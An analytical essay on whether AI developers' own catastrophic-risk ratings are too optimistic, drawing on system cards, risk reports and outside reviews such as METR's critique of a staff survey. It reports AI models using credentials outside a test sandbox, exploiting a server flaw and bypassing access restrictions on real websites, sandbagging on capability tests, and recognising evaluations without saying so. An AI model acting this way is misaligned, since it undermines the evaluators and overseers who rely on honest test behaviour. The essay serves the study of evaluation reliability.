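# Are AI Developers' Own Risk Ratings Too Optimistic, and How Can They Be Checked?

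## How developers reach a risk rating, and what would make it too optimistic

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), test new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. They then publish a risk rating, which is their conclusion about how dangerous the model is. The rating may be a phrase such as "very low" or "low", or a statement that the model has or has not reached some dangerous level of ability. The companies also sell these models, which raises the suspicion that their ratings understate the danger more often than they overstate it. Testing that suspicion takes care, because a wrong rating isn't necessarily the result of bias, and a badly argued rating may still be correct.

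Developers publish their risk ratings in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. In a risk report, which comes out periodically, a developer argues how much catastrophic risk its models and practices pose in total. Anthropic publishes a system card with every release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). OpenAI puts its ratings in the system card. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the assessment of catastrophic dangers begins on page 71, after chapters on other topics such as health advice and hallucination. Google issued a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety report, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

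A developer's safety framework determines which test results count as dangerous. It is the developer's own policy on which abilities are dangerous and what must follow when a model has them. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework", and the April 2026 edition was its fifth revision since September 2023. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, shows that the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons had changed again, so "not reached" in one document may not mean the same as "not reached" in the next. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds named High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Before launching a model that has reached one of these levels, Google DeepMind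 (2025) reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Employees write these documents, and executives approve the conclusions. Under the frameworks in force in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on thresholds. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decided after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic has since changed how it governs its risk reports, and its policy now provides for external review. An outside reviewer can publish a dissent, but the company still decides the rating.

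### One rating from threat model to label

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated four dangers. It rated sabotage by Anthropic's own models and the production of known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", automated research and development as "very low", and the production of novel chemical or biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. The rating for known weapons is the most useful to examine because Anthropic relied on both tests and safeguards to reach it.

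Anthropic began with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how. In this one, an individual or small group with modest resources uses an AI model to obtain a weapon that already exists, and the AI model raises a novice to something like an expert. Anthropic gave priority to pathogens that could start a pandemic because it reasoned that a chemical attacker would probably have to scale up many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice. The threat model determines which tests come next, and a danger outside every threat model gets no rating. Criminal use of Claude for hacking, for example, was not among the four threat models in February.

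In a controlled trial, participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had the internet, and the other had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Claude group scored 63 percent, give or take 13 points, and the control group scored 25 percent. This was an "uplift" of 2.53 times, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger safeguards. Every participant made critical errors. In a separate exercise, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the model over three days and noted substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition process. On two long virology tasks, Claude models scored 0.89 and 0.912, above a threshold of 0.8.

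Such figures depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. Anthropic removed safeguards, allowed five attempts at the virology tasks, and reported the higher score where another of its models had done better. These choices tend to raise the risk estimate. But Anthropic probably lowered the estimate by relying on a trial of Claude Opus 4 without repeating it on Claude Opus 4.6, the much newer model that the report focuses on.

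The results were below the threshold on the trial but above it on the virology tasks. Even the trial result, 2.53 against a threshold of 2.8, was not clearly below. The threshold of 2.8 times the control group's 25 percent is 70 percent, which falls within the trial result's range of 50 to 76 percent (63 plus or minus 13).

So somebody had to make a judgement, as Anthropic had already done when it launched Claude Opus 4. It was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for its stronger protections, and it has required them for comparable or more capable models since. Under this precautionary rule, doubt about the tests is a reason for more protection.

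The protections include classifiers (smaller programs that screen conversations live for dangerous content), rewards for people who find ways to bypass them, vetting of users who need an exemption, and controls against theft of the model. Anthropic describes these before rating the risk "very low but not negligible", so the rating covers the risk that remains when the safeguards work. If they fail, the rating is too low, however good the tests were. Such failures can happen. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million contractor exchanges over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported.

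### The ratings in late 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's newest rated model, which it released in two versions on 9 November 2026. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to approved organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Anthropic also judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that reaching this threshold means functionally replacing rare expert talent. The company has stopped arguing that its best models fall short of the threshold for known weapons, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats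 that model as able to help make them.

The judgement on automated AI research is more contentious. Anthropic also found this threshold uncrossed, and one reason it gave in the Opus 5.5 card was that its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Mythos 5.2 card, thezvi accepted the judgement on weapons, tentatively accepted the one on misalignment, and rejected the one on automated AI research. A few days earlier, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. The estimate concerned an internal model reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Because the central estimate is so close to two, a confident "not reached" is hard to defend, though the estimate does not prove that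 the threshold was reached.

OpenAI published its newest ratings in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported. Astra also meets the High threshold for self-improvement, the ability to contribute to improving AI systems. Sol does not, according to the determinations quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI first applied the Critical designation in September. Its *Path to Astra* explained that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

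On thezvi's reading, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several of Google's risk thresholds. More reassuringly, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although Google was automating some components. Kavukcuoglu's post *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) announced Google's stronger model of the same name on 28 October.

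OpenAI's "critical" describes what a model can do before OpenAI applies safeguards, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains afterwards, so comparing these ratings doesn't show that OpenAI's models are the most dangerous. A developer could set quite cautious thresholds and still be too optimistic about how much its safeguards achieve.

### Bias, random error and missing support

Let *r* be the risk that a developer states and *t* the true risk, both as probabilities of the same harm over the same period. The signed error of one rating is log *r* − log *t*. With logarithms to base 10, a developer who states 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 100 has an error of −1, and a developer who states 1 in 10 has an error of +1. Logarithms suit the purpose because the risks are small and the interesting quantity is the factor by which an estimate misses. Over *n* ratings the average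 is:

bias = (1/*n*) × Σ (log *rᵢ* − log *tᵢ*)

A set of ratings has an optimistic bias when this average is below zero.

Random error is different from bias. Suppose one developer's errors, in powers of ten, are −1, 0 and +1. Two of its three ratings are off by a factor of ten, but it has no bias because the errors average to zero. Another developer's error is always −0.3. Its misses are smaller, but it is biased because it reports about half the true risk every time. We can't distinguish these developers from a single bad rating. Threshold statements carry no probability, so for these we can measure a developer's bias by comparing how often it says a threshold hasn't been crossed when it has with how often it says a threshold has been crossed when it hasn't.

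An unsupported conclusion is a rating that the published evidence does not establish, whether or not it is true.

| | Published evidence supports the rating | Published evidence does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating is true** | The danger matches the rating, and a reader can check why | The danger matches the rating, but a reader must take the developer's word for it |
| **Rating is false** | Good evidence pointed the wrong way, for instance because the model hid an ability | The argument had a gap, and the danger lay in the gap |

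The "very low" rating for automated research in the February report belongs in the right-hand column, if METR (2026) is correct. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating, and they objected, among other things, to how the company interpreted a survey of its own staff. The rating could still belong in either row, because a poorly supported rating may be accurate. METR has itself separated the two questions. By October, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it was questioning the methodology of a risk report while affirming that the risk was low. A developer can also overstate a danger without support, so a count of unsupported ratings can't show bias until somebody works out whether those ratings tend to be too low or too high.

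### Why nobody can compute the bias directly

The true risk *t* is a probability, and the harms in question are rare or have never happened. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, ten years would pass without one about 90 percent of the time. If the chance were 10 percent a year, that would still happen about 35 percent of the time, so a decade without a catastrophe would only weakly distinguish two risks that differ tenfold. Models also change every few months, so *t* does not stay the same for a decade. And a developer that reports a high risk may respond by strengthening its safeguards, which lowers *t* and makes the original warning look excessive.

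The stated risk *r* is almost as hard to pin down, because "very low" has no fixed number. One reader may take it as 1 in 1,000 and another as 1 in a million, a difference of 3 on the logarithmic scale, which could be larger than any bias worth looking for. In the February report, Anthropic called the risk from automated research "low" in one passage and "very low" in another, and wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the impacts it feared. The labels are also coarse. Anthropic has rated the misalignment risk of Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 as "low", though their behavior differed widely in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment). According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

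Four kinds of evidence can substitute for the missing numbers: reviewers' disagreements, independent test results, later corrections, and incidents. Outside reviewers, who do not work for the developer, examine its argument and evidence. Their findings mainly show whether a conclusion is supported. If reviewers of many reports kept finding that the gaps in support favoured the reassuring answer, that would also be evidence of bias.

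In independent testing, outsiders run tests on the model themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and METR did for Mythos 5.2 before its release. Their results can reveal weak elicitation or a saturated test, one on which models already score so near the top that it no longer registers gains in ability. But outsiders face some of the same difficulties as the developer. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on a test, would mislead outside testers as well as employees. Closer access may help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot, begun in November, in which assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire,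 METR and Transluce work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees.

A developer comes closest to admitting that a rating was too optimistic when it later raises it. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, but the August report covered newer models than the February one. The change may therefore be due partly to an increase in risk and only partly to a mistake in February.

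An incident is an event in which a model did something it should not have, either in ordinary use or by going outside a test's intended limits. In October Anthropic described cases in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data behind a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, and none of these cases was close to a catastrophe. But small failures happen often enough to be counted, and they can contradict an assumption behind a rating, such as that a model stays within the limits its operators set. Developers usually have the logs and choose what to disclose, so a shortage of reported incidents is much weaker evidence for a rating than an incident is against it.

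## Why a developer's tests can understate what a model can do

When a developer declares that a model has not reached a capability threshold, it usually relies partly on tasks the model failed. A failure shows that the model did not manage the task with the prompts, tools and number of attempts the testers gave it, but someone with a different set-up might still get it to succeed. A success is much stronger evidence because, barring luck or cheating, it shows that the model can do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore describe test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities, which may be considerably greater.

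A model's success rate on a task depends on the conditions, which include the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any extra training. The model's ability is its highest success rate across all the conditions its users could arrange. Testers try only some of these conditions, so their best result, apart from luck in a small sample, is at most the model's ability. A developer who wants to show that a model falls short of a threshold needs an upper bound on its ability, which tests don't provide.

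Testers can partly escape this problem by using conditions that attackers can't arrange, such as a version of the model without safeguards. If testers are better at drawing out dangerous abilities than any likely attacker, their failures are good evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing tests overlooked important threats or didn't draw out abilities well enough. The testers' advantage would also disappear if someone stole the model. And it wouldn't help much with a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

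### Weak elicitation, missing tools and older versions

Barnett and Thiergart's main example of weak elicitation involves GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model at first exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of one common type. Another group then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies tools and organises the work into steps. Its success rate rose to 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several.

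*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR, which found that changing the elicitation affected results on certain multi-step tasks much more than changing the model version did. A developer that tests a new model with a poor set-up could therefore miss more ability than the model gained over its predecessor. But these measurements come from old models, and the gap between measured and actual ability could be quite different for a model released in late 2026. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that newer models, trained to use tools directly, may depend less on scaffolding, though they call this very uncertain.

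A second team can reveal weak elicitation by using its own tools to try to beat the developer's score. The developer can also publish its scores at increasing levels of testing effort. If the score was still rising when the testers stopped, they stopped too early. A plateau is better evidence that the tests measured the model's full ability, although a new tool might still raise the score.

A test score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If testers work on an unfinished model, further training may let the released version succeed where the earlier one failed. Anthropic's February risk report had a related weakness, because its bioweapon trial tested an older model. A model's abilities can also grow after release, and Barnett and Thiergart cite such improvements that brought models up to the level of much larger ones.

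Safety frameworks often include a margin for growth in a model's abilities after testing, meant to ensure that testers see a warning sign before a dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart object that the warning sign and the ability could appear at the same time. A developer can at least show how much the tested and released versions differ by naming the version it tested and repeating the hardest tests on the version it releases.

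### One attempt or ten

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task in 10 percent of single attempts, and that the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 0.9, and it fails ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. So it succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 65 percent of the time. In general, a model with a single-attempt success rate of *p* succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability:

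1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Success rate in one attempt | At least one success in 5 | In 10 | In 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26.0% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 95.8% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 89.3% | 99.9% |

If the developer had set its threshold at 50 percent, the model would fall far below it with a 10 percent success rate on a single attempt, but above it with a 65 percent success rate over ten attempts. Readers would probably consider the same model unreliable if they saw only the first figure and useful if they saw only the second.

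Which figure better reflects the real danger depends on how much a failed attempt sets the user back. Someone looking for a software flaw can often easily check whether an attempt worked and then run the model again, so the ten-attempt figure is more informative. Ten answers are much less useful to someone who can't tell which one is right. In biology, checking an answer may require a long experiment, so the single-attempt figure is often the better guide.

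Readers can't use the formula to work out how a model would score on a whole test with more attempts, because an average of 10 percent can come from very different mixes of easy and hard tasks. If the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, ten attempts leave its score at 10 percent. If it solves half the tasks 20 percent of the time and never solves the rest, ten attempts raise its score to about 45 percent. The highest possible score with ten independent attempts is about 65 percent, which requires every task to be equally hard for the model. For readers to know the effect of more attempts, the developer has to run them and publish the scores with and without them.

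Published scores are often based on different numbers of attempts per task. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6's system card, reports that the model scored about 100 percent on the cybersecurity test Cybench with thirty attempts per task, and 66 percent on another, CyberGym, with one attempt. The tests are different, so the gap between these scores doesn't measure the effect of extra attempts. The Cybench score is also hard to interpret on its own, because a model that solved every task only one time in five would score almost 100 percent with thirty attempts, as the table shows.

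### Saturated tests

A developer will understate what a new model can do if it takes similar scores for an old and a new model on a saturated test as a sign that little has changed. A near-perfect score can't support the claim that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic acknowledged this in the Opus 4.6 system card, writing that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy" (quoted in gu-log's blog post *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026). ASL-4 was the next tier in Anthropic's scale of dangerous ability. The post adds that Anthropic also considered all current cybersecurity tests saturated, although a score of 66 percent on CyberGym appears to leave some room for improvement.

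Biology tests have had the same problem. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, examined the three public biology tests that developers used most often. Two were already largely saturated by June 2025. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the best model scored 43.8 percent and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic had called this test saturated too because its model had outscored the experts, but Ho and Berg thought that was probably a mistake. A test can still measure gains after models overtake human experts, as long as their scores are well below the maximum.

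Readers can spot saturation if a developer publishes the scores of several successive models beside the highest achievable score, but measuring how much the models differ in capability requires a harder test.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, mainly threatens tests of behaviour, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which concerns these tests, warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Evaluation awareness also matters for tests of ability, because a model that can recognise them could underperform on them and nowhere else.

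In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Google's score rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these models are now several releases old, and the trend gives little reason to expect their successors to do worse.

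In that experiment the researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested, which a model might never consider on its own. Developers usually count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during training, according to an Anthropic system card that Li and colleagues cite. Such counts miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down, so they too are lower bounds. Li and colleagues treat the answers to direct questions as an upper bound, provided the model answers honestly.

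A newer model can be better at identifying tests than an older one, yet mention them less often. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, the older model identified 12.5 percent of tests and the newer one 45.5 percent. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Somebody who saw only the mentions would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

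thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic describing its own improved figure as "confounded" because the model could often recognise tests without mentioning them. The measures disagreed again for Claude Opus 4.8. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the model voiced more awareness of being tested than its recent predecessors, but another of Anthropic's measures suggested less, and Anthropic seemed confident that this other measure was wrong.

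Examining a model's internal activity might settle such disagreements. But researchers rarely know whether a model recognised a particular test, so they have nothing to check their methods against. Donnelly and colleagues trained an openly available model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a certain symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of method for reading internal activity, and none reliably detected when the model recognised a test.

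Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues. Those cues were mostly typical of exams. Without special instructions, the model marked about 91 percent of its answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and none on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the tests that matter most for a risk rating.

So far, models' awareness of being tested may not have changed the results much. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour. Yet models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to an Anthropic risk report described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If so, the comparison behind the finding of modest effects may be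 missing some cases of awareness. OpenAI added a similar caution to its GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Developers can check whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Li and colleagues also want them to publish a score with each test result showing how aware the model was of being tested, so that readers know which results to trust less.

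### Sandbagging

Sandbagging would lower a capability score directly. A person might instruct a model to do it, or the model might do it to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces, a possibility that Anthropic's risk report also considers. The evidence that models sandbag without instructions is thin. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 System Cards*, a newsletter article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex occasionally sandbagged without instructions on certain capability tests, such as biology trivia. The news site Sify reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes underperformed without being detected, but researchers had told it to evade monitoring in those tests.

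*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether testers would notice models underperforming. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests. Another team tried to identify which ones. The testers classified one model correctly, then two once the rules let them train the models, which is still fewer than expected from flipping a coin. The contest was small, and its sandbagging models were deliberately trained to underperform. A model that wrote out its reasons for underperforming might be easier to catch.

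More encouragingly, all the sandbagging models in the contest recovered their full performance when researchers trained them on a single correct demonstration of a test task. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But the higher score is a better lower bound on what the model can do either way, so a developer who only wants to measure capability doesn't need that proof.

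This remedy requires a correct demonstration. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply one for a task beyond human ability, such as finding a kind of software flaw that people don't yet know exists. Taylor and colleagues note that the models they made to underperform may have been easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms without being made to.

### Errors that overstate the danger

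Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A test result can set a minimum for what a model can do on the test but not for the harm it could cause, because the test usually covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. This is a serious problem in biology. According to Ho and Berg, automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's biology tests in 2025, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

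The three most common public tests differ in how well they represent practical work. Ho and Berg compare many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy to a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find errors that the test's designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test is more realistic because it covers practical troubleshooting that people can't easily look up. However, none of these tests measures the physical skill that people acquire through practice, or access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and difficult to obtain without attracting notice.

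Ho and Berg conclude that a poor score on such tests is reassuring, but a good score is ambiguous. This is compatible with the argument that test results show only the minimum a model can do, as long as the testers tried hard to bring out its abilities. Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that can't answer them even with good prompts and tools probably wouldn't help much with the rest of the work. By 2025 the best models scored too well for their results to be reassuring.

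A high score can still be a concern even though the tests leave out laboratory work. Ho and Berg note that expert virologists don't seem to regard hands-on skill as a much greater obstacle than the others, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They found no strong evidence in the tests that language models enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but they thought Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 was largely justified because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

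Watching people attempt practical tasks would give better evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for controlled studies under realistic conditions and argues against relying on assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour. SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test, has an obvious interest in defending such tests, but it accepts much of this argument. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks experiments on whether AI helps people with biological tasks as the strongest evidence, and argues that other tests are still useful as weaker evidence.

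Researchers have since run a laboratory trial with novices, but such trials can also overstate or understate the danger. Ho and Berg warn that a trial may overstate it if the task is too simple or if the trial provides a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. A trial may understate it if it's much shorter than a real attempt or its participants are less determined than a real attacker.

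Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences, or may cheat on a test of ability by exploiting the fact that it is a test. Testers can often find such cases by reading records of what the model did, and should do so for high scores as well as low ones.

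Which of these errors is larger probably depends on the danger, so a developer can't assume that they cancel out. In cybersecurity, a test can require a model to find and exploit a real flaw, which is close to what an attacker would do, so weak elicitation is likely to make the result too low. But even there, a test may leave out defenders who would notice the attack. In biology, the tests leave out physical work, and that may affect the result more than weak elicitation does.

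## How test results and staff opinion become a risk rating

A test score becomes a risk rating only when somebody decides what the score means. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in a June 2025 post on his blog ailabwatch, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, that developers rarely explained this decision. He wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported that their models did well on dangerous tasks, then declared the models safe enough without saying why.

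One of Stein-Perlman's examples was o3, which OpenAI tested on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model came close to saturating one of the four tests and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which put them just short of its High threshold. He thought the results looked more like those of a model that already had the ability, and OpenAI hadn't said what score would change its conclusion. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro after publishing results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought even a model stronger than an expert would be safe.

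Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so this comparison didn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Stein-Perlman also noticed that when Anthropic rated an earlier model, it had called its LAB-Bench biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported scores below the threshold on the same test without mentioning that earlier judgment.

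Stein-Perlman wasn't claiming that all these models were dangerous. He thought Meta was right that one of its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but that its tests were so poor that its reasoning was "totally wrong".

His criticism is now partly out of date. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists each piece of evidence on automated research beside the result, and for one test it gives the score above which the company could no longer rule out the ability. By August, Anthropic was setting out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, so critics can say exactly which ones they reject. However, it still rates some models by comparison. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 bases the overall conclusion on the model not advancing beyond the company's most capable one, so any error in the stronger model's rating carries over to the weaker model.

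### The evidence for one "very low" rating

Anthropic's February rating of automated research shows what happens when a developer's tests stop being informative. The danger was that AI would speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that AI systems with dangerous goals would gain control of new technology. Anthropic mainly asked the simpler question of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, because a model that couldn't do that job couldn't replace the whole research staff either.

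| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average | The model has limits, but in programming rather than research |
| First set of internal research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks | Very little, because the test is saturated |
| Second set of internal research tasks | Scored 0.613, above a line of 0.6 | The test no longer rules out entry-level ability |
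| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, by Anthropic's account | Depends on the questions and how staff answered them |
| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady for about a year | Weak evidence, because Anthropic had low confidence in the estimate |

A score below 0.6, a threshold the test's designer had set by judgement, would have been evidence that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but a score above it didn't show that the model was equivalent. Anthropic could therefore keep its rating without contradicting itself. But it could no longer use the test to support that rating, so it relied mostly on the survey.

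Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It included people from infrastructure and maintenance because earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. Staff said the model couldn't manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

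### What METR found in the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, assesses this rating and uses the survey questions, which Anthropic had shared privately. On the most important question, the lowest answer staff could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Five of the 16 at first gave another answer. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to these five, whose answers implied more risk, but not to the eleven whose answers implied less. It said the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no.

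METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one person did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up. It expected Anthropic to revise the report to disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the scaffolding improvements and the report had left out. METR wrote an updated review on that assumption but recommends its original review, which covers the report as first published. These corrections would make the description of the survey accurate without making the survey itself more informative.

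The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic put "ASL 4" in the survey's title and told staff at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do, though it classed the problem as minor. It was more concerned about whether staff could judge such things at all. Its own randomised trials of software developers had made it doubt that people are well calibrated about how AI affects their work. It doubted even more that they could estimate the best performance of a model they had hardly used.

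### What sixteen answers can show

If fifteen people each put the chance at 40 percent, all of them would choose the lowest option. Fifteen people who put it at 1 percent would choose it too, so Anthropic would report the same result for both groups. The number of people who agree doesn't lower the figure either, because they are all estimating the chance of the same event, and the average of fifteen estimates of 40 percent is 40 percent.

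A simple model of the risk shows how much this matters:

risk of catastrophe = P(model has the ability) × P(catastrophe, if it has the ability)

If staff put the first probability below 50 percent, the risk is less than half of what it would be if the model certainly had the ability. To cut the risk by a factor of a hundred, they would have to put that probability below 1 percent. Anthropic based its "very low" rating on the limits of the model's abilities, so it needed this probability to reduce the risk greatly, but the survey established only a factor of two. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance" to the survey or letting people enter any percentage.

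In Anthropic's favour, automating a whole research department is much harder than replacing one junior researcher, so it must be less likely than whatever staff had in mind. But the survey doesn't show how much less likely. METR also objects that AI could dramatically speed up research without automating all of it. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry already covered dramatic acceleration as well as full automation, so an argument against full automation alone left part of the danger unexamined.

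The selective follow-up creates a different error. Suppose that 4 of the 16 respondents believe the model meets the threshold, and that each of the 16 has a 20 percent chance of giving the wrong answer by mistake. On average, 3.2 of the 4 believers and 2.4 of the other 12 will say that the model meets the threshold.

| | Believers counted | Others counted by mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 3.2 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
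| After correcting only those who reported the belief | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| After correcting everyone | 4 | 0 | 4 |

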